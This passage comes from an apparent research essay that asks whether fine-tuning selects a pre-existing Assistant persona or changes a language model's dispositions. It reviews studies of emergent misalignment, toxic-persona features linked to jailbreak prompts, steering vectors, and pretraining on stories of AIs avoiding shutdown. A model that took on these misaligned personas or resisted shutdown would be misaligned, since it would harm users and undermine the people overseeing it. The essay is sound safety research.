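Suppose the Assistant persona has a weight of 0.8 after one sentence of the farmer's diary and 0.2 after a page. If the Assistant always reports the preferred side of the coin and the farmer reports each side half the time, the preferred side comes up 90% of the time after one sentence and 60% after a page. With more of the diary, this rate should approach 50%. If the rate levels off at 75% instead, tuning has probably changed what the model writes for the farmer.

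A third control is a matched model with the opposite preference. The experimenter tunes two copies of the base model by the same recipe, one to choose maths problems over poems and the other to do the opposite. Both tasks are harmless, so a filter for dangerous topics can't affect the result.

If the coin lands in favour of maths 80% of the time in the first copy and 60% in the second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, measures the lean towards maths that both copies share, perhaps because of the wording or the rest of the tuning data. Half the difference, 0.49, is the effect of the trained preference. An experimenter with only the first copy would have attributed the whole 1.39 to the trained preference.

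## Whether the tuned model's representations were already in the base model

The tests so far compare the text that models write, but researchers can also compare the internal states that produce it. If tuning selects a persona, the tuned model should represent the Assistant with features that the base model already used for characters in stories, interviews and forum posts. If tuning changes the model's dispositions, the tuned model could have new features, or old ones could have new effects.

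Finding a persona feature in the tuned model that was absent from the base model would be hard to reconcile with the strict form of persona selection. If the feature was already in the base model, both hypotheses remain possible, and telling them apart requires checking how the tuned model uses it.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for that token, called *activations*, which the next layer uses to compute a new list. We can treat each list as a vector, h, and many concepts seem to correspond to *directions* in the space of these vectors. For example, if d is a direction for sarcasm, h extends further along d when the text is sarcastic.

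A model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, because only a few concepts matter for any one token. A *sparse autoencoder* uses this to split activations into separately readable features. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as

h ≈ b + Σ_j f_j · d_j

where b is a constant vector, d_j is the direction of feature j, and f_j is that feature's strength on the current token. Its training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher reads the passages where its strength is highest. To find out what it does, they steer the model with d_j and look at how the text changes.

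Lieberum and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders trained on a base model also work well on its tuned version. This suggests that tuning leaves most features in place, though there may be exceptions.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is the full account of the OpenAI research in which training on bad car advice led GPT-4o to suggest robbing a bank. The researchers used pretraining text to train an autoencoder on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. They then applied it to the tuned GPT-4o before and after further training on good or bad advice, so the study compares two tuned models using features learned from the base model.

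They measured each feature's average strength on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, ranked the features by how much this average rose across nine models trained on bad data, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They picked the ten features that caused the most misalignment and read the passages where each was most active.

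The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the *toxic persona* feature, was tenth in the original ranking. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the mansions they had shelled. In chat logs, it was most active on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, especially by giving it an immoral persona. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad data. The change in its strength also separated every misaligned model in this comparison from every aligned one.

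When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, a feature for toxic speech became substantially more active with only 5% bad data, while measured misalignment was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature would be active in any model that writes toxic speech, but its increase before any measured misalignment is evidence that its activity is not only a by-product of harmful answers.

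These results fit the idea that training on bad advice makes a villain more probable, but there doesn't seem to be a single villain. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and they had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for satire did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice had a more active feature for understatement. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern from any one feature. This could result from a mixture of bad personas or from separate tendencies that belong to no persona.

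The feature was also mostly inactive in GPT-4o models trained on human-written code and answers, which gave some misaligned answers whether or not the data contained mistakes. These models had also become incoherent, and when Wang and colleagues excluded the versions with too many incoherent answers, misalignment fell below 1%. Counting harmful answers would not have distinguished these models from the ones trained on bad advice, although their internal states differed.

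### Prompts and training move the same vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found directions for character traits without an autoencoder. For a trait such as evil, they wrote system prompts that call for the trait and others that call for its opposite. A second model checked that the answers matched the prompts. They then averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted:

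v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding a trait's vector to a model's activations makes the model show the trait. Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, examples in context and training can all move the activations along the same vector. They also used an autoencoder to break the vectors into features, and found that the vector for evil contained features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These features were active on pretraining text about those subjects.

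If training moves the activations the same way as a prompt does, it may also work the same way, by changing which speaker the model predicts. But v reflects whatever evil answers have in common, including hostile words, so anything that makes answers more hostile would move activations along v. Li and colleagues found that an evil prompt and training on insecure code both made answers more evil, but often on different questions, a difference that an average over many questions would hide.

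In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant persona and found a direction that tracks how much a character resembles an AI assistant. In tuned models, the Assistant is at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters. When they steered models away from this extreme, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants, and emotional conversations could cause a similar drift. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters with the Assistant's qualities.

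This is good evidence that tuning didn't build the Assistant from nothing. But tuning could have moved the Assistant further along the axis than any character in the base model. Suppose the most assistant-like characters in the base model, a librarian and a careers adviser, score 7 and 8, and the tuned Assistant scores 12. No weighted average of the base model's characters can exceed 8, so tuning would have exaggerated those characters as well as choosing among them. Tuning can also make all of a model's activations larger, so the experimenter should divide each score by the typical size of that model's activations before comparing the two models.

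### Tracing the vectors back through pretraining

Chen and colleagues extracted their vectors from tuned models, so the vectors could have formed during tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies saved throughout pretraining. Base models don't follow system prompts reliably, so the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm and asked what he would do if he found his neighbour's wallet. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) from 17 copies.

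The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works once a model writes coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous vector still had little effect at the end of pretraining.

The researchers conclude that the same direction persists through all the stages of tuning, because even very early vectors can steer the finished assistant. That is a little stronger than their measurements support. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the ones from the end of pretraining, so only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lay along the later direction. Two random vectors in a space this large would have a cosine close to zero, so the overlap is real but partial. The content of the evil answers also shifted, with sadism becoming more common as pretraining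 went on.

Tuning reduced the vectors' effects mostly during preference training. Training by imitation reduced only the effect of the impolite vector, and reinforcement learning made little further difference. The researchers describe this as weakening personas that pretraining had already set.

A change in priors could explain the reduction. For example, if steering adds 3 to the log-odds of an evil answer and those log-odds start at −2, the probability rises from 12% to 73%. If preference training has lowered them to −6, the same vector raises the probability only from 0.2% to 5%. The vector looks much weaker, although its effect on the log-odds is the same. But preference training could also have weakened the vector's effect on later layers, which would be a change of disposition. As with examples in context, plotting the log-odds at several strengths would distinguish a lower prior from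 a weaker effect. The experiment used only one strength for each combination of model and trait, so we can't tell from its results which happened.

The results were weaker for evil in Apertus-8B, the other model the researchers tested. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the tuned version, while vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly worked better. The claim that early vectors still work after tuning therefore has the least support for evil, the trait that matters most for safety.

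### Features specific to the tuned model

An autoencoder trained only on a base model can't contain a feature that first appeared during tuning. Researchers can use a *crosscoder* to look for new features, because it learns one set of features for both models. Each feature has a single strength on a given token but two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the tuned model's. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero length, the feature appears to be new.

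Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, at the middle layer. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that appeared to be new, but most of them were artefacts of its training. To keep features sparse, that training adds a penalty for each active feature:

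f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

where f is the feature's strength and ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. If the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two features, one for each model, the penalties are f · ‖d_base‖ and f · ‖d_tuned‖. These add up to the same total, so nothing discourages the crosscoder from splitting an old concept and listing half of it as new. The penalty can also shrink a base direction to zero when the base model uses the feature only weakly.

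Minder and colleagues identified these cases by testing whether each apparently new feature helped to rebuild the base model's activations. They then trained a different crosscoder that limits the number of active features to an average of 100. Splitting a concept into two features uses two of those places instead of one, and the artefacts nearly disappeared. The features that remained were easy to interpret.

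Several of these features concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, and was strongly active when a user complained about French people but inactive when a user asked how to build a bomb. Other features respond to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experiences. One that responds to questions about the model's experiences was more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?"

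About 40% of the new features were active mainly on the markers of the chat template. These features are weak evidence against persona selection, because any model tuned with a template has to learn what its markers mean. They may only help the model recognise that the Assistant is about to speak. A useful control would be to tune a second copy of the base model with the same template to answer as a pirate. Features that appear in both tuned models probably represent the chat format, while features that appear only in the assistant model are more likely to be part of how the Assistant behaves.

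A small share of new features can have a large effect. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added selected features, and let the tuned model's later layers finish the computation. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the tuned model's own. Near the start of an answer, adding the 1,588 features most specific to the tuned model, about 2% of the crosscoder's more than 70,000, reduced the divergence by 50%. The next 1,588 reduced it by 6%. Copying the tuned model's activations only at the template markers worked about as well as adding the first set. These tests don't measure what tuning changed in the later layers, because those layers came from the tuned model throughout.

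### Old features with new uses

Tuning can preserve a feature but change when the model uses it. In the standard crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which an apparently new feature pointed in nearly the same direction as one that had apparently disappeared. Each pair was probably a single concept that the crosscoder had split. But in 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly on different text. The base and tuned models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but apply them in different contexts, a change that counting directions alone would miss.

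The opposite mistake is also possible. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new contexts. In the improved crosscoder, none of the apparently new features pointed in nearly the same direction as any base model feature. This is some evidence that they are new, but several old features combined could also produce a direction unlike any one of them.

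The toxic persona feature raises the same problem. Suppose that in the original GPT-4o its average strength is 0 when the model writes a kind nurse's lines, 1 for the Assistant's and 8 for a villain's, and that training on bad advice raises the Assistant's to 5. If the nurse stays at 0 and the villain at 8, training has changed only the Assistant's character, which fits persona selection. If the nurse rises to 4, training has changed other characters too, through a feature that pretraining created. Wang and colleagues measured the feature on questions put to the Assistant, so their results are consistent with both outcomes.

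### What the tools could miss

Wang and colleagues say their case was favourable because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and because the extra training was short and narrow, so the model's representations probably stayed similar. They suggest that longer tuning may require crosscoders or other tools. That could apply to turning a base model into an assistant, which takes much more training than getting GPT-4o to give bad advice about cars.

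One check is to compare how much of the variation in each model's activations the base model's autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If it misses 10% in the base model and 11% in the tuned model, there is little sign that tuning added new representations. If it misses 30% in the tuned model, the features it does find could be a misleading sample of what the tuned model represents.

Even a crosscoder trained on both models misses much of the difference between them. When Minder and colleagues added all its features to the base model's activations, the KL divergence from the tuned model fell by 78% near the start of an answer but by only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the tuned model's activations that the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it could. Because the crosscoder doesn't divide this remainder into features,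 we can't tell how much of it came from pretraining.

Researchers may also favour features that look like personas. Vetter and colleagues used Wang's method with a matched control, subtracting the changes caused by good advice from those caused by bad advice. In each domain, they took the 200 features that increased most and chose among them by hand, prioritising those whose descriptions mentioned uncensored personas, harmful content, deception or sarcasm. This is a sensible way to find features that control misalignment, but it biases a test of whether misalignment depends on personas. It would probably leave out features with no clear description, and features built during tuning may be especially hard to describe because pretraining text might contain few good examples of what they represent.

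An experimenter could measure how often a tool misses new features by testing it on models where the answer is known. They might tune one copy of a base model to follow an invented rule that no human writer follows, such as choosing its examples according to the number of vowels in the question. They would tune another to imitate a character the base model already plays well. Apart from features for the template, the tool should find a new feature in the first copy and few or none in the second. If it misses the invented rule, finding few new features in an ordinary assistant is only weak evidence that there are few.

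## Whether adding an activation vector can replace the weight change

If training only makes one persona more probable, adding a vector that moves the untuned model's activations towards that persona should have much the same effect. Bigelow and colleagues found that a fixed vector can shift a persona's log-odds by a constant, the same change that strict persona selection attributes to tuning. In a *substitution test*, an experimenter checks whether such a vector can replace the *weight difference* (the tuned model's parameters minus the untuned model's).

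The experimenter runs both models on the same prompts and averages the difference between their activations at one layer:

v = average over prompts x of [h_tuned(x) − h_untuned(x)]

They add v to the untuned model's activations while it answers new prompts, and measure how much of the trained behaviour appears. Then they remove v from the tuned model and measure how much remains. The result of the first step is the *recovered fraction*:

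recovered fraction = (steered rate − untuned rate) / (tuned rate − untuned rate)

Suppose the untuned model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the tuned model 40% and the steered model 30%. Adding the vector v then reproduces 28 of the 38 percentage points that tuning added, or about 74%. If removing v from the tuned model lowers its rate from 40% to 21%, that eliminates 19 of the 38 points, or 50%. The two figures can differ because training may have produced the behaviour in more than one way.

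The tuned and steered models can also give harmful answers at the same rate but to different prompts. If each gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 prompts, the recovered fraction is about 100%, but by chance only about 16 prompts would get harmful answers from both. The experimenter should therefore compare the answers prompt by prompt, or measure how much the vector reduces the KL divergence from the tuned model.

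### Recovering more than 100%

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tried adding the vector in six models. They trained each model on insecure code, computed v from 6,000 coding requests, and added three times v to the original model while it read a prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. The test prompts asked for help with things like disinformation and illegal goods. For four of the models, the rates of coherent harmful answers on one benchmark give these recovered fractions:

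| Model | Original | Trained on insecure code | Original plus vector | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 118% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 149% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 278% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | Not meaningful |

The fraction has no useful meaning for Llama because training slightly reduced the behaviour that the vector was supposed to reproduce.

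The other values depend heavily on the vector's strength. In a separate series of runs on Qwen3.5-27B, the harmful rate was 0.3% with v at its measured size, 37.4% at 2.5 times that and 12.8% at three times. At five times it was zero, because almost none of the answers were coherent. Someone who chose the strength after seeing these results could report nearly any recovered fraction. In at least one set-up, Cao and colleagues also added vectors at four neighbouring layers. Each layer mostly adds to the activations it receives, so the vectors' combined effect on the activations was probably far more than three times the change from training.

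The steered models didn't behave quite like the trained ones either. Their harmful answers contained fewer traces of code, and they answered some requests that the trained models refused. Vectors from training on secure code, a useful control, had no comparable effect. But Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) in which even random vectors weakened refusals, so the test should also include a random vector of the same length.

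### When an adapter acts like a vector

Cao and colleagues trained their models with a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small trainable addition to weights that otherwise stay fixed. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapter changes the result to

W x + B A x

where A and B are two thin matrices. The number of rows in A, which is also the number of columns in B, is the adapter's *rank*. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full training adjusts 25 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 1 has only 10,000. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds (a · x) b. Only the strength, a · x, depends on the prompt.

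If a · x is close to 2 on every prompt, the adapter acts like the constant vector 2b. But a · x could instead be 6 on coding requests and 0 on everything else. If a third of the prompts are coding requests, the adapter's average output is still 2b, but adding 2b on every prompt would be too weak for coding requests and would change conversations that the adapter doesn't affect.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that some adapters in Gemma 3 12B acted much like constant vectors. The paper covers cases in which a model learns something that its training data only implies. For instance, a model trained to choose the riskier of two options, without labels showing which is riskier, may describe itself as a risk-taker.

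One experiment put an adapter in a single layer and compared the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter moved activations along nearly the same line on both texts. This doesn't show that the adapter's strength was constant, because the absolute value of a cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths or on whether they point in the same or opposite directions.

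The researchers also extracted a vector from each adapter and used it alone. In a task about identifying an unnamed mathematical function, the extracted vectors matched the adapter when added in early layers, but they varied more and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did about as well as the adapters or better, although here the researchers added them only at the function's code name.

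Training a vector from scratch is itself a form of tuning, so if the vector reproduces the behaviour, this shows that a vector could produce it, not that the original training worked that way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that one trained vector, added at a single layer, could recover a substantial fraction of full training's improvement on reasoning problems. Better reasoning isn't obviously a change of character, so adding a constant vector can apparently improve a skill as well as change a persona.

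A constant vector can have an effect that depends on the prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the same vector at the last token every time, yet the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the training task. The vector seems to have changed which earlier tokens the later layers attended to, so that they responded to the trigger when it was present.

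### The same data with different training methods

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared adapters with full training on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code. They asked the trained models eight questions unrelated to code. To find a misalignment direction, they subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the change that training had made to the model's activations. The results for Qwen2.5-32B were:

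| What training could change | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The adapter rates each come from a single run, but the contrast between rank 32 and full training held up in four further runs.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to learn insecure coding separately, so it uses a malicious persona the model already has, while full training has room to build a separate solution for code. As evidence, they found that pushing the original model in the misalignment direction made insecure code easier to predict, but the same push made almost no difference after full training. However, the push also made secure code easier to predict, by about 70% as much, so most of its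 benefit did not depend on the code being insecure.

The difference between training methods is a problem for the idea that narrow training works by inference about the speaker, because the examples give the same evidence about who wrote the code no matter how many weights training can change. A defender of persona selection could reply that full training selected the otherwise decent saboteur from the earlier example, provided that the untuned model could already play such a character.

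Full training can still cause broad misalignment. After full training on bad medical advice, the same model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time, and OpenAI's researchers found that full training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. Low-rank adapters don't always cause broad misalignment. When trained on insecure code, they had little effect on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

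### Transplanting and removing the direction

Drake and Eberstadt also added the misalignment direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. The effect is small, and the average excludes a fourth run whose source model gave too few misaligned answers to define a direction.

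The experiment used a second model because steering the base model mostly made it incoherent. In a later test with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model did express the misalignment, while two instruction-tuned models resisted it. Whether a transplanted vector works may therefore depend as much on the receiving model and the steering strength as on the vector's direction.

Removing the direction had a larger effect. In the most effective group of layers of the model fully trained on bad medical advice, deleting the part of the activations along the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction made no such difference. Training on good medical advice gave a rate of about 1%, so removal eliminated roughly 57% of the effect of the bad advice. Deleting the direction in every layer reduced the rate to 3.1% but made the answers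 less coherent.

Drake and Eberstadt then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the misalignment direction. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. With random pushes, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%. They think training compensated by moving the model further towards misalignment. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite intervention useful, because adding a trait's vector during training reduces the pressure to learn the trait.

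Drake and Eberstadt trained an adapter for the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code and deleted the direction throughout training. The resulting model's coherent prose answers were misaligned 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. They attribute the contrast between the two experiments to the training data. But the experiments also differed in model size and training method, and one deleted the direction while the other pushed against it. A model can cancel a constant push by learning a larger shift the other way, but a shift along a deleted direction has no effect.

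### Different data, similar directions?

If different kinds of bad data all select the same villainous persona, they should move the model's activations in similar directions. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the directions were similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8 between models trained on different datasets. Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the data. In Olmo, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code.

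Format seems to be part of the reason. When Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as computer code and trained Qwen on it, the new direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original one. The content was the same, so these directions must reflect more than the adviser's character.

Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it from 4.5% to 1.3%. If both directions represented the same villain, removing the insecure-code direction should also have reduced misalignment.

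High cosines can also mislead. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whatever the text, and two vectors may look similar only because both lie along the high-variance directions. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by *whitening*, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening reduced the cosine between the directions from financial and extreme sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest of the six whitened cosines was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, while repeated training on the same code gave values from 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the datasets bring out partly related forms of misalignment, with no single direction common to all.

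Arturi and colleagues argued in 2025 that misaligned models have *shared parameter subspaces*, meaning that the weight differences from different datasets lie largely along the same limited set of directions. Models trained on good advice in the same format are an important control, because their weight differences may lie along those directions too.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared parts of the network in three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The misalignment depended partly on *attention heads*, which carry information between tokens, and some of the important heads were in the same locations in all three models. Restoring the original contributions of five heads in each model reduced misalignment more than restoring those of other heads in the same layers. Each kind of training could have selected the same villain persona, or it could have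 weakened the same mechanism for refusing harmful requests.

### Subtracting one trained model from another

A weight difference can also serve as a steering vector. In *weight arithmetic*, an experimenter prompts a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and trains one copy on the resulting answers without the prompt. They train a second copy on answers that show the opposite trait. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the two copies' parameters, then

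w = θ₊ − θ₋

Changes common to both copies, such as learning the format of the answers, mostly cancel. Adding a multiple of w to the original model's parameters should then bring out the trait.

Researchers have compared weight arithmetic with persona vectors, which also come from prompts that call for a trait and its opposite. Weight arithmetic worked better on sycophancy questions unlike those in the training data, where persona vectors had surprisingly little effect, especially on the content of the answers as opposed to their tone. Persona vectors also generalised less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical behaviour when the researchers steered towards evil.

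Both methods began with answers from prompted personas, so a vector can miss part of a change even when the aim was only to bring out a persona. This is probably because a weight difference can move activations by different amounts on different prompts. This weakens the earlier prediction that a fixed vector will miss part of the effect if tuning changes a disposition, since the vector may also miss part of the effect if tuning selects a persona.

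### What vectors and weight differences can't settle

The size of a weight difference doesn't show how much the model's behavior has changed. Training the rank-1 adapter adjusted far fewer parameters than full training, but produced far more misalignment. A small weight change could either select a persona or create a new habit.

A constant vector can also produce a new disposition. Suppose tuning adds a vector at the last layer that raises the logit of the word "scarecrow" by 5, whichever character is speaking. Where that word had a 1% chance of coming next, it now has a 60% chance. The sailor and the comedian will both tell more scarecrow jokes. Adding this vector to the untuned model would reproduce the full effect, even though tuning had changed every character.

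Conversely, persona selection may require different shifts on different prompts. Take the earlier example in which tuning multiplies the Assistant persona's odds by 1,000, and suppose that the model's activations along some direction are proportional to the Assistant's probability:

| Prompt | Assistant's probability before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request | 50% | 99.9% | 49.9 points |
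| Conversation with an assistant | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 0.1 points |
| Page from a ship's log | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |

The average change is about 17 points. A constant vector of that size would be much too weak for the vague request and would give the Assistant a 17% chance of writing the ship's log. If the activations were proportional to the log-odds instead, the change would be the same for all three prompts, and a constant vector would reproduce it exactly. The recovered fraction therefore depends partly on how the model represents probabilities, even when tuning has changed only the prior.

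Narrow training may also make constant vectors seem more important than they are in ordinary assistants. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 narrowly trained models and averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Adding these averages to the trained models' activations made the models write text that resembled their training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice began recommending high-growth stocks.

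When the researchers removed the difference vectors, the models predicted their training data less well and unrelated text better. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly eliminated the vectors. The researchers suspect that the vectors are a form of overfitting to examples that all concern one subject, and warn that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for models tuned to chat. A high recovered fraction after training on insecure code is therefore weak evidence about how a base model becomes an assistant.

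### Testing what persona directions leave out

A more informative test measures what remains after persona directions chosen beforehand have explained as much as they can. Before tuning, the experimenter records the average activations of perhaps 200 characters in the base model, including several kinds of assistant. The differences between these averages define a set of persona directions. After tuning, the experimenter divides the activation change on each prompt into two parts:

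h_tuned(x) − h_untuned(x) = s(x) + r(x)

where s(x) is the part that some combination of the persona directions can reproduce, and r(x) is the *residual*. Because s(x) can differ between prompts, this test allows for selection that requires different shifts. The experimenter then adds each part separately to the untuned model.

Suppose adding both parts raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 40%. If s(x) alone raises it to 38%, persona directions can account for nearly all of the effect. If s(x) alone raises it only to 5% and r(x) alone raises it to 35%, most of the effect comes from something other than the listed characters. That would be evidence of disposition change, especially if r(x) also affects what the model writes for the sailor or the user.

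The directions have to come from the model as it was before tuning. Drake and Eberstadt derived their direction from the answers of models that were already misaligned, so a disposition created by tuning could have contributed to it. They found that a classifier could detect a version of the direction in the base model, but this doesn't show that any persona in the base model used it.

A residual can also arise without a new disposition, because it could be an unfamiliar way of producing a familiar persona. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds often had low cosine similarity. These vectors also differed greatly from the obvious one, the difference between the activations for the function's real name and for its code name.

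The experimenter can estimate the size of such a residual by prompting the base model to play one of the 200 characters and training a copy of the model on the answers. Because this copy is trained to imitate a known persona, its residual provides a standard for comparison. The experimenter should also replace the persona directions with an equal number of random ones, since any large set of directions will explain part of the change by chance. The result would count against persona selection only if r(x) had a clearly larger effect in the tuned model than in the copy.

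The outcome may change as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to selected internal features during training, which suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data. The misalignment returned with longer training, possibly through other features or through directions that the selected features didn't capture. An experimenter who tests only an early checkpoint might find that persona directions explain nearly all of the change in behaviour, and miss a change they don't explain that develops later.

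## Changing which personas the pretraining data contain

The tests described so far don't control which personas the pretraining data contain, so a defender of persona selection can still explain a surprising result by proposing another persona afterwards. To avoid this problem, experimenters can pretrain several copies of a model on the same text, adding descriptions of different characters to each copy's data, and then tune all the copies in the same way. If the tuned models differ more than repeated runs with identical data and tuning would, the added text is responsible.

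Such a difference isn't enough to support persona selection, because a model whose dispositions have changed also keeps much of what it learned in pretraining. Persona selection makes the narrower prediction that the tuned models will differ in the same ways as the planted characters, even in traits that don't appear in the tuning data.

### Good and bad AIs in the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model read ordinary text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two read the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AIs in high-stakes situations either behave well or misbehave. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations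 with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

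The added text could have taught the models the right answers directly, since there were about 2,800 documents of each kind for every situation in the middle column. The last column is a partial check on this, because no document covered its situations. The documents about well-behaved AIs had just as large an effect there, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. They may still have learned only to prefer the cautious option in any question of this kind. One could test this by asking them what a ruthless human executive would do in the same situations. If they answer that the executive would be cautious too, the documents have changed more than the AI character.

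Tice and colleagues then tuned all four models in the same way. When the system prompt specified a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The same tuning therefore produced assistants that behaved differently, as persona selection predicts.

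The results for the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs fit persona selection less well. Before tuning, it was the most misaligned model, but afterwards it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. If the two models differed only in the probability they gave to a bad AI, identical tuning should have shifted the log-odds equally and left the same model more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on documents about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. In that case, the documents also changed how well the model could distinguish good characters from bad ones. But the initial gap was small, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the reversal could be due to chance.

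### Larger models and longer tuning

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another copy on 230,000 about misbehaving ones. They gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

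On Tice's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On most tests with realistic conversations, the model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs scored about the same, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

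Persona selection predicts that documents about good and bad AIs will push a model in opposite directions. In these conversations they sometimes pushed it in the same direction, and on one test the documents about bad AIs led to better behaviour. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may simply make alignment failures more salient to the model. They also report that the effects of the documents about bad AIs tended to disappear during reasoning training. A null result after so much tuning is hard to interpret, because the tuning may have overwritten a persona that the documents had planted. Testing the model at several points during tuning would show whether that persona was ever there.

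### A persona that comments on what the model reads

Tice's documents describe AIs from the outside, whereas Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added text in the desired persona's own voice throughout pretraining. They wrote a constitution for the persona and had another model insert short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents. Each reflection follows a marker for the assistant, comments on the text so far and cites relevant articles of the constitution. The reflections increased the amount of training text by only 0.55%.

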